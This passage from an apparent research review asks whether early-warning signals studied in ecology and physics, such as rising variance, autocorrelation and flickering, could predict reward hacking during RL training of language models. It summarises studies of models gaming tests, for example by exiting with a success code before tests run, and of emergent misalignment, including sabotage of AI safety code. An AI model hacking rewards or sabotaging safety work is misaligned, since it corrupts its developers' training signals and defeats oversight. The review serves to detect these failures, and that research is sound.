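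OpenAI plotted three seeds both individually and as a mean, so averaging can't hide the shape of a single run. It also varied the batch size. Larger batches reached ramp defense in fewer updates, and the runs with the two smallest sizes never converged. Batch size therefore affects whether the stages appear, but OpenAI didn't test whether each shift gets sharper with batch size, and it didn't restore earlier conditions to look for hysteresis. New behavior may also be hard to spot from reward curves, because a new skill doesn't always change the reward visibly if the other team adapts at the same time.

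### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its training data changed as it improved. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained it for a million steps and saved networks along the way. For each saved network, they trained linear probes, simple models that predict a human chess concept, such as whether the king is in check, from the network's internal activations. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until around step 32,000 and then improved quickly. An earlier version of the paper (2021) also found consistent timing in a second training run.

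Opening play changed at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, the network spread its probability almost evenly over all opening moves. It then adopted the king's pawn opening, 1. e4, within about 10,000 steps. The combined probability of four popular replies to that move rose from 20% to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues compare this to the "phase transition"-like shifts seen in language models and note that adopting 1. e4 took only 1% of the training time.

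That percentage depends on the length of training, which they call arbitrary. The rise took 40% as long as the 25,000 steps before it. Smooth growth laws for a rare exploit can be steeper than that. Under the GRPO law, an exploit starting at 0.16% climbs from 10% to 90% in 21% of the time it needs to reach 50%. Explaining the opening moves therefore doesn't require anything beyond ordinary amplification.

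A better candidate for a true transition comes from comparing runs. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies that strong players consider about equally good, a knight move known as the Berlin defense and a pawn move to a6. The four networks had these preferences at the end of training:

| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin defense | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% | 48.7% |
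| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% | 45.4% |

On average, AlphaZero appears undecided between the two replies, although every network strongly prefers one. This partly meets the second test, which requires two settled behaviors under the same setting. To meet it fully, each preference would also have to recover after being disturbed. One way to check is to fine-tune a network toward the other reply, resume normal training and see whether its original preference returns. If the replies are equal in value, normal training may not restore the preference, and the split would only show that early chance preferences reinforce themselves.

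### Entropy collapse

In RL of language models, entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a large drop in entropy that ends at a very low level, and traces the drop mainly to tokens in answers with a positive advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop behind the collapse. Reinforcing successful answers makes the model explore less, so it finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set. This loop seems able to produce a tipping point.

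The published curves don't look like one. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers 11 models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and then kept sliding toward zero. The fall is fastest at the start, with no stable plateau for the model to tip out of. A smooth formula also links the two main measurements,

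R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Without any intervention, entropy also fell gradually in all three models in *UloRL* (2025). A higher sampling temperature delays the decline but doesn't stop it, according to earlier findings that *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) summarizes. "Collapse" describes where entropy ends up better than how it gets there.

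*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a much more abrupt failure in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, a method meant to prevent entropy collapse. Accuracy on a math benchmark fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% by step 4,000 and never recovered. The model's answers ran up to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

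This resembles a system with two stable states. Once almost every rollout in a group fails, they all earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, and the updates can do almost nothing to restore the earlier behavior. But the evidence comes from one run, and the drop could have taken anywhere from one step to 400. Low entropy was not enough to cause such a failure. In the same study, another method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model kept 71% accuracy on the same benchmark. An alarm based only on the entropy level would have given a false warning in that run.

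### Singular learning theory in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why RL might move in stages. It extends singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings produce the same behavior. The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner that spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as data arrives.

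The learner weighs regret against complexity. Regret, written G, is how far a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. Complexity is measured by the local learning coefficient λ, which is lower when a larger volume of nearby weights performs almost equally well. After n episodes, the score of a region of weights (its free energy) is roughly

F = nG + λ log n,

and the learner prefers the region with the lowest score. The first term grows faster, so a simple policy with more regret can win early and lose later. If the better policy has δG less regret and δλ more complexity, it takes over at the critical sample size n*, where

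n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

For example, with δλ = 98 and δG = 0.05, the switch comes after about 19,000 episodes (n*). Around that point, the probability of the better policy rises from 10% to 90% within about 100 episodes, or 0.5% of n*. With δλ = 2, the switch comes after about 215 episodes, and the same rise takes about half of n*. The idealized transition therefore sharpens as the complexity gap grows, much as a physical phase transition sharpens as the system gets larger.

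To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agents typically began by moving up or left at random. Many then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Long plateaus separated fairly quick changes. In 25 runs at one setting, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over the three phases. They had picked that setting because it most often produced both transitions, so the three-phase pattern isn't typical of every setting, and in some others the agents skipped the middle phase.

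The design avoids both artifacts fairly well. Elliott and colleagues show the transition times of 14 or 15 separate runs at each of 12 settings, and they found that moderately different thresholds for detecting a phase barely changed those times. They didn't look for hysteresis or test whether the agents' transitions sharpen with network size. The corner-seeking policy is a plateau that training eventually leaves rather than a second permanent state, because the best policy always goes straight to the cheese.

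If language models follow the same pattern, an exploit that is simpler than honest work should appear early, while a complicated exploit with a higher proxy reward could appear suddenly after a long plateau of honest behavior. It is far from certain that they do, since Elliott and colleagues say the exact link between the Bayesian learner and ordinary gradient training is still an open problem. λ also may not give early warning, because in the gridworld it rose during the transitions, and the study doesn't show that it rises beforehand.

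### Misalignment that arrives with hacking

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what else changes when a language model learns to hack. They gave a pretrained model information about specific exploits, such as making the program exit with a success code before the tests ran. This information was either in the prompt or in synthetic documents added to the training data. They then trained the model with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Scores on several unrelated misalignment evaluations rose at about the point where hacking took hold. The trained model attempted to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of trials. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behavior to broad harmful conduct emergent misalignment.

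The shared timing suggests that hacking and misalignment are linked, but it is poor evidence for a phase transition in either. Suppose the misalignment score is always one fifth of the hack rate. When hacking jumps from 2% to 90%, misalignment jumps from 0.4% to 18% over the same steps, even though it has no threshold of its own. Plotting misalignment against the hack rate, or against the total number of hacks reinforced so far, would show whether misalignment has a separate threshold.

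In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. When the models knew of the exploits only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

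Misalignment was much less consistent. One of the most misaligned models, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, behaved badly in 65% of trials in an evaluation about framing a colleague, but in only 2.5% of answers to a standard set of questions. Training on the synthetic documents alone raised two models' misalignment scores before any hacking occurred, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen in their models. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues evaluated misalignment only at a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so those runs can't show whether misalignment and hacking rose together.

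They suspect that their models may have just memorized three exploits, and that a wider variety would teach a more general habit of seeking reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a similar explanation for the spread, in which the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. If more variety does have this effect, the number of different exploits could be a control parameter for emergent misalignment that experimenters could vary.

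In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero after the model had learned to hack. With further training, the model learned to hack again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this. Repeated switching could indicate two competing states, but a reward near zero means the model was failing at honest work too, so a general breakdown of training seems at least as likely.

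### Grokking and fine-tuning

Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy in ordinary supervised training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It soon memorized its training examples but handled new ones well only thousands of steps later. The researchers worked out the algorithm that the finished network used and measured how well its components performed earlier in training. Those components had improved gradually long before test accuracy jumped. These measurements would have given plenty of warning of the jump, but the researchers could design them only after analyzing the finished network.

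Emergent misalignment also occurs in fine-tuning without RL. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, using an adapter so small that a single direction described its effect. They found a sharp transition in which that direction rotated quickly and the size of the gradient peaked. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, found that the behavior changed later than the gradient peak suggested. If this delay holds up, the gradient peak could serve as an early warning.

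A sudden rotation may not mark a change in behavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar setup with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. It reports a sudden rotation around step 200 of the first training phase, but the rotation didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in later phases.

Their experiment is also the closest thing to a hysteresis test for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice failed to bring it back. The effect of the good advice seemed to persist largely because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

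### Tests still missing for reward hacking

No published study appears to have run any of the four tests in full on reward hacking. Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transitions" but didn't measure whether a switch gets sharper with size.

A size test would vary the exploit's bonus across the range where the switch occurs and measure the width of that range. It would repeat this for several model sizes and, separately, for several batch sizes, then compare the widths.

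To test for two stable behaviors, one could train two versions of a model on the same reward, starting from different hack rates. In the case from Moya and colleagues where hacks, correct answers and failures each have their own logit, the hacks' share of accepted answers should fall if it starts at 40% and rise if it starts at 60%. The two-behavior model with a KL penalty predicts that both versions end up at the same hack rate. Repeated runs from one starting model are less informative but easier to get. Wu and Tang found the same sequence of phases with all five seeds, so there was no sign of a split in their environment.

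Testing for hysteresis requires raising the bonus until the model hacks and then lowering it again, continuing from the hacking model each time. Golechha and colleagues compared several KL penalties, but each run started from a model that hadn't yet learned to hack during RL, so they covered only one direction. Experiments that re-expose a model to an exploit after its hacking has been removed are also relevant, although faster relearning could reflect memory rather than two stable states.

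Slow training can also look like hysteresis. In the logistic version of the two-behavior model, the log-odds of hacking approach their resting value with a time constant of 1/(ηβ), which is 4,000 steps when η = 0.05 and β = 0.005. A sweep that spends only 200 steps at each bonus would lag in both directions, so the upward and downward paths would differ even though each bonus has only one resting point. A slow enough sweep would close this gap but would not remove true hysteresis.

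Fluctuations are the easiest of the four properties to study, because every run already records its proxy reward at each step, and often its hack rate too. They are also the only one that could serve as a warning within a single run, before the switch happens.

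## The theory of early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists have tried for two decades to use growing fluctuations as a practical warning of sudden change. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) combined work from several fields and suggested that the same signals might appear in many kinds of systems approaching a critical threshold, from lakes to financial markets. The physics behind these signals is older. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), Léon Van Hove identified the effect in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, and Christian Wissel later applied it to simple systems near a bifurcation.

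### A ball in a flattening valley

The state of a system is like a ball in a valley filled with syrup. The ball's position is whatever one measures, such as the amount of algae in a lake, and the bottom of the valley is a stable state. Small random shocks push the ball away from the bottom, and the slopes bring it back. If conditions change so that the valley gets flatter, shocks carry the ball further and it returns more slowly, which is called critical slowing down.

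Close to the bottom, a single equation describes the motion:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW.

Here x is the distance from the stable state, λ is the recovery rate, σ is the size of the shocks, and dW is the random shock in a short time dt. Without shocks, a disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in a time of 1/λ. The shocks add σ² to the variance per unit of time, while the pull toward the bottom removes 2λ times the variance. The two balance when

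variance = σ²/(2λ).

After a time Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any disturbance remains. This fraction is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements taken Δt apart. As λ falls toward zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. The table shows the change for Δt = 1.

| Recovery rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
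|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1σ² | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.5σ² | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5σ² | 0.90 |

Variance can also rise just because the shocks get larger. If they double in size, the variance quadruples, but the autocorrelation stays the same because σ doesn't appear in its formula. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of slowing down than a rise in variance alone.

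The autocorrelation depends on the time between measurements, Δt. With Δt = 10, it would be almost zero at λ = 1 and reach only 0.37 at λ = 0.1, so most of the approach would be undetectable. Measurement error also makes the early part harder to detect. With Δt = 1, if the error adds 0.5σ² to the variance, the measured autocorrelation at λ = 1 is 0.18 instead of 0.37, although at λ = 0.1 it is still 0.82.

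### The fold and the transcritical bifurcation

In a fold bifurcation, a stable state disappears. The simplest example is dx/dt = μ − x². When μ is positive, the system has a stable state at x = √μ (the valley bottom) and an unstable one at x = −√μ (the ridge beside it). As μ falls to zero, the valley bottom and the ridge meet and vanish, and the ball rolls away to whatever other stable state exists. The recovery rate is λ = 2√μ.

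*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) uses a model of grazed vegetation with such a fold. The vegetation declines gradually as grazing increases, then collapses when the grazing rate passes about 2.60. With the paper's parameters, the vegetation recovers only after grazing falls below about 1.79, an example of hysteresis.

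In this model, λ is 0.78 at a grazing rate of 1, 0.47 at 2 and 0.19 at 2.5. Much of the slowing comes late because, near a fold, λ shrinks with the square root of the distance to the threshold. The square of λ therefore falls in almost a straight line, and extending that line from the values at 1 and 2 gives a collapse at 2.58, very close to the true threshold. Doing the same with λ itself gives 3.5. Forecasting the threshold requires knowing the type of bifurcation and having far more precise estimates of λ than most data allow.

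In a transcritical bifurcation, two states exchange stability. The simplest example is dx/dt = μx − x², where x is never negative. When μ is below 0, the only stable state is x = 0. When μ is above 0, that state is unstable and the system settles at x = μ. The recovery rate λ is the absolute value of μ, so here λ does fall in a straight line. The new state grows continuously from zero, so slowing down can precede a change with no jump. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite work by Sonia Kéfi and colleagues that makes the same point about ecosystems. The signals also appear before gradual transitions, so an observer can't use them to tell whether the coming change will be gradual or abrupt.

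A laser passes through a transcritical bifurcation when it switches on. Below the threshold, a disturbance in the light decays at rate 1 − A, where A is the pump power divided by the threshold power, while a disturbance in the energy stored in the laser material decays at a fixed rate γ. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) briefly changed how much light the laser lost and timed its response. With short changes, the average response lasted longest at the threshold, but the laser hardly responded below it. With longer changes, the response lengthened as the pump power rose and peaked at 98% of the threshold, which gave some warning.

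An earlier experiment disturbed the pump power instead and found no slowing down. Below the threshold, this disturbance affects only the stored energy, which recovers at the same rate no matter how close the bifurcation is. One can therefore miss a bifurcation by measuring the wrong variable.

### An infection's reproduction number near one

Disease emergence has the same mathematics. The reproduction number R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Below R = 1, each chain of infection dies out, and above it an epidemic can grow. If people recover at rate γ, small outbreaks fade at the rate

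λ = γ(1 − R),

which reaches zero at R = 1. Suppose that imported cases arrive at random at a constant average rate. In the standard model of this process, the average number of infected people is proportional to 1/(1 − R) and the variance to 1/(1 − R)².

Suppose a disease has an R of 10 in an unvaccinated population and a vaccine protects completely. If vaccination coverage falls from 95% to 91%, R rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The average number of cases grows fivefold and the variance 25-fold. With an average infectious period of one week, the autocorrelation between weekly counts rises from 0.61 to 0.90. Slowing down alone would raise the variance only fivefold. The rest of the increase comes from the larger number of cases, each of which adds randomness.

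These signals could show a slow loss of immunity before any large epidemic. They would give little or no warning of a new variant that suddenly raises R from 0.5 to 2. Low case counts and incomplete reporting also make the autocorrelation hard to measure, as measurement error does. Because epidemics start by chance, R can stay above 1 for some time before an imported case sets one off.

### The standard procedure

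Dakos and colleagues set out the usual way to look for slowing down in a single series of measurements. They tested it on 1,000 steps of their grazing model, during which the grazing rate rose slowly past the fold.

1. Select evenly spaced data from before the suspected transition. They stopped at step 970, where the vegetation collapsed.
2. Detrend the data by subtracting a smoothed version of the series. Otherwise a drifting average can produce a false signal.
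3. Compute the indicator in a rolling window. Theirs covered 485 points, half of the series, and moved forward one step at a time.
4. Measure the indicator's trend with Kendall's tau.
5. Compare that trend with the trends in artificial data from a null model, in which no transition is approaching.

Kendall's tau compares every pair of values in a sequence. With n values, C pairs in which the later value is higher and D pairs in which it is lower,

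τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.45, 0.60 has five rising pairs and one falling pair, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A steady rise gives 1 and a steady fall gives −1.

Neighboring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so the indicator drifts smoothly and can show a strong trend by chance. The null model matters because an ordinary significance test for τ does not account for this. Dakos and colleagues fitted a model with constant statistical properties to the detrended data, generated 1,000 artificial series from it, and computed τ for each.

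The lag-1 autocorrelation passed this test, with τ = 0.944 and P ≤ 0.001. The standard deviation (P = 0.073) and the skewness (P = 0.8), which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, did not reach the usual 5% level, even though the simulation was known to contain a fold. The trend in autocorrelation was also significant for every window length and degree of smoothing tested. The trend in standard deviation was less robust, and it turned negative in some cases where the smoothing followed the data so closely that it removed most of the fluctuations.

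Short windows make detection much harder. Between two separate windows of 100 measurements each, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.61 is only about twice its standard error, even though λ has halved. Longer windows reduce the error but average over older data, so they show a change later.

The test was also run with hindsight. The grazing rate passed the critical value around step 956, so the selected data included a few points from after the bifurcation. A live monitor has to repeat the test as data arrive, without information about where the series will end, and each repetition adds to the chance of a false alarm unless the threshold accounts for repeated testing.

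### Flickering

When the shocks are large, the ball can cross the ridge into another valley and later return. Repeated crossings are called flickering. Slowing down concerns small movements within one valley, whereas flickering requires that a second valley already exist and that shocks be strong enough to reach it. *Flickering as an early warning signal* points out that in very noisy conditions the jumps can begin far from any bifurcation, where slowing down isn't relevant and its indicators would probably fail.

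Flickering leaves a different statistical pattern. Suppose two states lie a distance D apart and the system spends a share q of its time in the new one. The jumps then contribute q(1 − q)D² to the variance. This is 0.09D² when q is 10%, 0.25D² at 50%, and 0.09D² again at 90%, so variance peaks when the system divides its time equally between the states and falls as the new state takes over. Dakos and colleagues saw this in a second simulation of 10,000 steps, with shocks five times as large and randomly varying inflows of new vegetation. Visits to the overgrazed state became more frequent after about step 2,000. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell.

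Autocorrelation can rise or fall. If the system leaves its two states at rates a and b, and the jumps dominate the fluctuations, the lag-1 autocorrelation is about exp(−(a + b)Δt). It stays near 1 when jumps are rare and falls when they become frequent. Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2012) found that variance rose while autocorrelation and skewness fell in both the records and a model of a Chinese lake, starting 10 to 30 years before the lake turned eutrophic, meaning overloaded with nutrients and algae. They attributed the pattern to flickering, since slowing down would have raised the autocorrelation.

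One can also test for two states directly. Dakos and colleagues did this with 500 points of their flickering data, comparing a model with one set of dynamics against a model that switches between two sets when the vegetation crosses a threshold. The switching model fitted significantly better (P < 0.0001). They note that flickering isn't strictly an early warning, because the system has already visited the new state. Flickering indicates only that the system may later stay in that state permanently.

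### Tipping without slowing down

*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) uses a common classification of abrupt shifts, or tipping, by cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slowly changing parameter makes the current state unstable. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks push the system into another stable state. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than the system can follow.

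Noise-induced tipping can happen without any change in the valley. If the ridge is a height h above the bottom and the shocks are small, the chance of escape per unit of time is roughly proportional to exp(−2h/σ²). If h and σ stay constant, so do this chance and the expected variance and autocorrelation. Sharma, Dutta and Gupta (2015), in *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression*, compared shifts caused by a bifurcation with shifts caused by noise in a model of a gene that switches between low and high protein production. The usual indicators predicted the bifurcation shifts more easily, and their success also depended on the kind of noise.

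Real cases can combine an approaching bifurcation with noise-driven escape. As a system nears a fold, the valley it sits in gets flatter and shallower. If the valley's depth h drops from 4σ² to 2σ², where σ is the noise amplitude, escapes become about 55 times as frequent. A noisy system will then often tip before it reaches the bifurcation, which shortens the warning.

In rate-induced tipping, the valley keeps its shape but slides sideways. The ball lags behind and rides up one wall, whose slope pushes it along. If the valley moves faster than the steepest part of that wall can push the ball, the ball goes over the ridge. The bottom of the valley is a stable resting point at every position, so a calculation that holds conditions fixed would find no bifurcation.

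Fast change also shortens the warning before an ordinary bifurcation. Pavithran and Sujith heated a wire mesh in a tube of flowing air. When they raised the power in slow steps, the air began to oscillate loudly at about 600 watts. When they raised the heater's voltage continuously, the oscillations started at a higher power, with a delay of about 470 watts at one of the faster rates. The lag-1 autocorrelation increased well before the oscillations began, but the variance increased only at about the same time as they did. The warning time from autocorrelation shrank as the voltage rose faster, following an inverse power law, and Pavithran and Sujith caution that at very fast rates it may be too short for any response.

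The laser experiment had a similar result. When Marconi and colleagues increased the pump power continuously, the laser responded most slowly after the threshold instead of at it. Their theory predicted this peak in response time at 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4% past the threshold for three rates of increase, each twice the one before, and the measurements partly agreed. An observer waiting for the peak would have noticed the bifurcation only after it had happened.

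Sometimes the indicators suggest that a system is becoming more stable when it is becoming more likely to escape. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a valley that narrows while its ridge stays the same height. The walls become steeper, so the ball returns faster, but the ridge is also closer. If the width shrinks by a factor k, the recovery rate rises by k² and the system behaves as if time ran k² times as fast. Halving the width of a valley with λ = 1 therefore makes the system escape four times as quickly, but it also cuts the variance to a quarter and lowers the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.02, changes that would usually indicate a much more stable system.

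Titus and colleagues simulated a population that loses territory and dies out if its numbers drop too low. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half as the territory shrank, and all 5,000 simulated populations died out within 871 time units. Falling indicators aren't a reliable alarm either, because a population can become safer while they fall if the valley gets deeper as it narrows. A valley that flattens and narrows together may produce no trend. They conclude that a good model of the system is needed before relying on a rise or a fall in the indicators.

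### The record outside AI

The best supporting evidence comes from experiments. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports on a lake to which researchers gradually added top predators over three years, and a neighboring lake they monitored for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012) used replicate populations of yeast and mapped their bifurcation in the laboratory, so the location of the tipping point was known. Near that point, fluctuations in population density became larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

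In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) reviewed published case studies and found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of them. But this doesn't show how often new forecasts would succeed, because many studies start from a transition that is already known, and those that find no signal may be less likely to be published.

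Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show how selecting known transitions can create false support for early-warning signals. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. The corresponding mistake here is to confuse how often a signal precedes known transitions with how often a transition follows the signal. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of systems that are about to tip and in 10% of the others. If only 2% of systems are about to tip, about 16% of the alarms are correct.

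Early-warning signals can also appear before a collapse that happens by chance. One set of simulations modeled populations under constant conditions, with no bifurcation approaching. In 266 simulations selected because the population had collapsed by chance, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to trend upward before the collapse than in simulations not selected for collapse. A population that dies out by chance has to move away from its stable size in a quick run of losses. Successive counts in that run are close to each other and far from the average, which raises both indicators in the last windows before the collapse.

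Boettiger and Hastings don't count these warnings as correct, even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the forecast such a population was still more likely to return to its stable size. They also fitted a model of an approaching fold to each of the 266 series, and none of the fits falsely indicated one. This more specific method seems less vulnerable to the bias, although they don't claim it is immune. Experiments that keep every replicate, including those that never tip, avoid the problem.

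The largest study here of early-warning signals before epileptic seizures found little evidence of slowing down, although seizures had seemed a promising application. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) analyzed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. It compared autocorrelation and variance in the four hours before each seizure with those at other times, then repeated the comparison with randomly rearranged seizure times. Of 1,647 recording sites, 235 showed a significant difference in autocorrelation and 190 in variance, but most of those sites indicated speeding up rather than slowing down. Only two or three patients had credible signs of slowing down, at 1% to 2% of their sites.

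The indicators also followed a strong 24-hour rhythm, probably in part because of sleep. Anyone who looked only at the hours before a few seizures could have mistaken an ordinary daily rise for a warning. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that seizures may involve noise-induced or rate-induced tipping, in which case the theory of slowing down would not predict a signal.

A simulated climate transition gave another negative result. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023) applied the standard procedure to a simplified model in which rising carbon dioxide causes low clouds to break up abruptly. Autocorrelation showed no upward trend in any of the model's five variables, and variance showed one only in cloud cover, so tracking any of the other four would have revealed neither signal before the breakup.

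### Learned detectors

Researchers can train a neural network to recognize what happens before a transition instead of choosing an indicator in advance. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues describe several such detectors. Bury and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict specific types of bifurcation from a time series. Variance and autocorrelation rise before several types, so they can't identify which one is coming. Deb and colleagues built a similar detector to distinguish critical transitions, smooth transitions, and no transition. Huang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability of rate-induced tipping, which may occur without critical slowing down.

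These detectors have to learn from examples that include transitions. Simulations can supply many, but a detector trained on them may fail on a real system whose shocks, measurement errors or speed of change differ from those in the simulations. The prosecutor's fallacy applies here as well, because a high score on a test set in which half the series tip is weak evidence of what share of alarms will be correct when tipping is rare.

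Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues predict tipping points without data from past transitions. They train a network only on behavior from before the tipping point, use it to forecast far ahead, and check each forecast against a known physical law. Because the network was not trained on the new regime, its forecasts should start to violate the law at about the time the real system tips. They set the alarm threshold based on the size of the violations in ordinary forecasts, which lets them choose the false-alarm rate. In the cloud model, the method predicted the breakup nearly two and a half years ahead with an error of 10 days. It requires at least partial knowledge of a law that the system obeys, and the five test runs came from the same simulated model as the 45 training runs.

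## Whether variance, autocorrelation and flickering could warn of reward hacking

Critical slowing down occurs only when a stable state gradually loses its stability, and for reward hacking that state would have to be honest behavior. If the exploit became slightly more common by chance, further training would make it rare again, and this correction would get slower as the onset approached. Training makes this correction only while the exploit earns less proxy reward than honest work, that is, while the gap Δ in the growth laws is negative.

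### Does honest behavior start out stable?

| Situation | Honest behavior before onset | Slowing down expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit pays more from the first step | Unstable, since the exploit is already growing | No |
| Exploit's advantage slowly rises past zero | Stable at first, then unstable | Possibly |
| Model discovers a much better exploit | Stable until the discovery | No, the change is too sudden |
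| Honest and hacking policies are both stable | Stable until chance pushes the model out | Only if the honest state also weakens |

In most experiments, the exploit probably increases reward from the first step of training. In Prime Intellect's experiment with planted words, for example, using the word always added to the hidden reward. The odds of the exploit grow from the start of such a run, even while the hack rate is low and appears stable. There is no stable state gradually losing its stability, so any rise in variance or autocorrelation must have another cause.

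Slowing down can occur if Δ starts negative and slowly crosses zero. Suppose attempts to rig the tests work 50% of the time, while a curriculum of harder and harder problems lowers the honest success rate from 80% to 40%. Under the logistic law with η = 0.05, the odds of a hack shrink by 1.5% per step at first and by 0.25% per step once honest success has dropped to 55%, then grow once it falls below 50%. A disturbance takes 67 steps to shrink to 37% of its size at the start, and 400 steps when honest success is at 55%. The crossing is a transcritical bifurcation, the same kind that occurs when an infection's reproduction number passes 1.

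Δ doesn't necessarily cross zero when honest reward stops improving. In Prime Intellect's runs, a visible task that the model had already mastered made the planted word spread faster, but using the word had increased reward from the start.

The comparison with infections is also incomplete because the two-behavior model has no equivalent of imported cases, which cause the small outbreaks that provide the signal below the epidemic threshold. While Δ is negative, the hack rate falls toward zero. Random updates make its log-odds wander in the same way before and after Δ becomes positive. New training problems could act as imports if the model hasn't yet learned to avoid the exploit on them. A KL penalty doesn't provide a warning signal, because it returns the log-odds to their resting point at the rate ηβ whatever the value of Δ, so recovery doesn't slow as Δ approaches zero.

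Under the plain policy-gradient law, a rare exploit fades slowly at any distance from the crossing. With Δ = −0.3 and η = 0.05, a hack rate of 1% takes about 6,700 steps to halve. Most runs would end before anyone could measure that recovery time, let alone detect it lengthening.

The speed of training is also a problem. Clarke et al. (2026) describe slowing down as measurable in low-dimensional systems that stay close to a quasi-equilibrium, a resting state that shifts gradually. A language model in RL is rarely in such a state because its honest skills change from step to step. If honest success in the example fell from 80% to 50% over 200 steps, the whole approach to the crossing would take half as long as a single recovery near it.

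Even with a steady supply of imports, slower recovery might provide little warning beyond the average hack rate itself. If new problems add a constant amount ε to the hack rate at each step, the average settles at ε/λ, where λ is the recovery rate. In the example, that average rises sixfold as honest success falls from 80% to 55%, so an observer could watch the average instead.

Bee colonies are a useful comparison because models of their collapse contain the same type of bifurcation. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) followed five hives that mites eventually destroyed and five treated hives. They scored each indicator by its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. On daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32, autocorrelation 0.48, and a falling average temperature 0.57. With readings every 20 minutes,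 variance scored 0.53, autocorrelation 0.38, and the falling average 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but their simulations suggest why the indicators did badly. A one-year record never gave a lasting significant trend, and in an idealized 27-year record a significant trend took about four years to appear.

### Variance peaks too late

The theory of critical slowing down concerns how much the hack rate fluctuates from step to step, but training logs more often record the spread of rewards across rollouts within one step. If each rollout either hacks or doesn't, and the hack rate is p, the variance across rollouts is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half of them hack.

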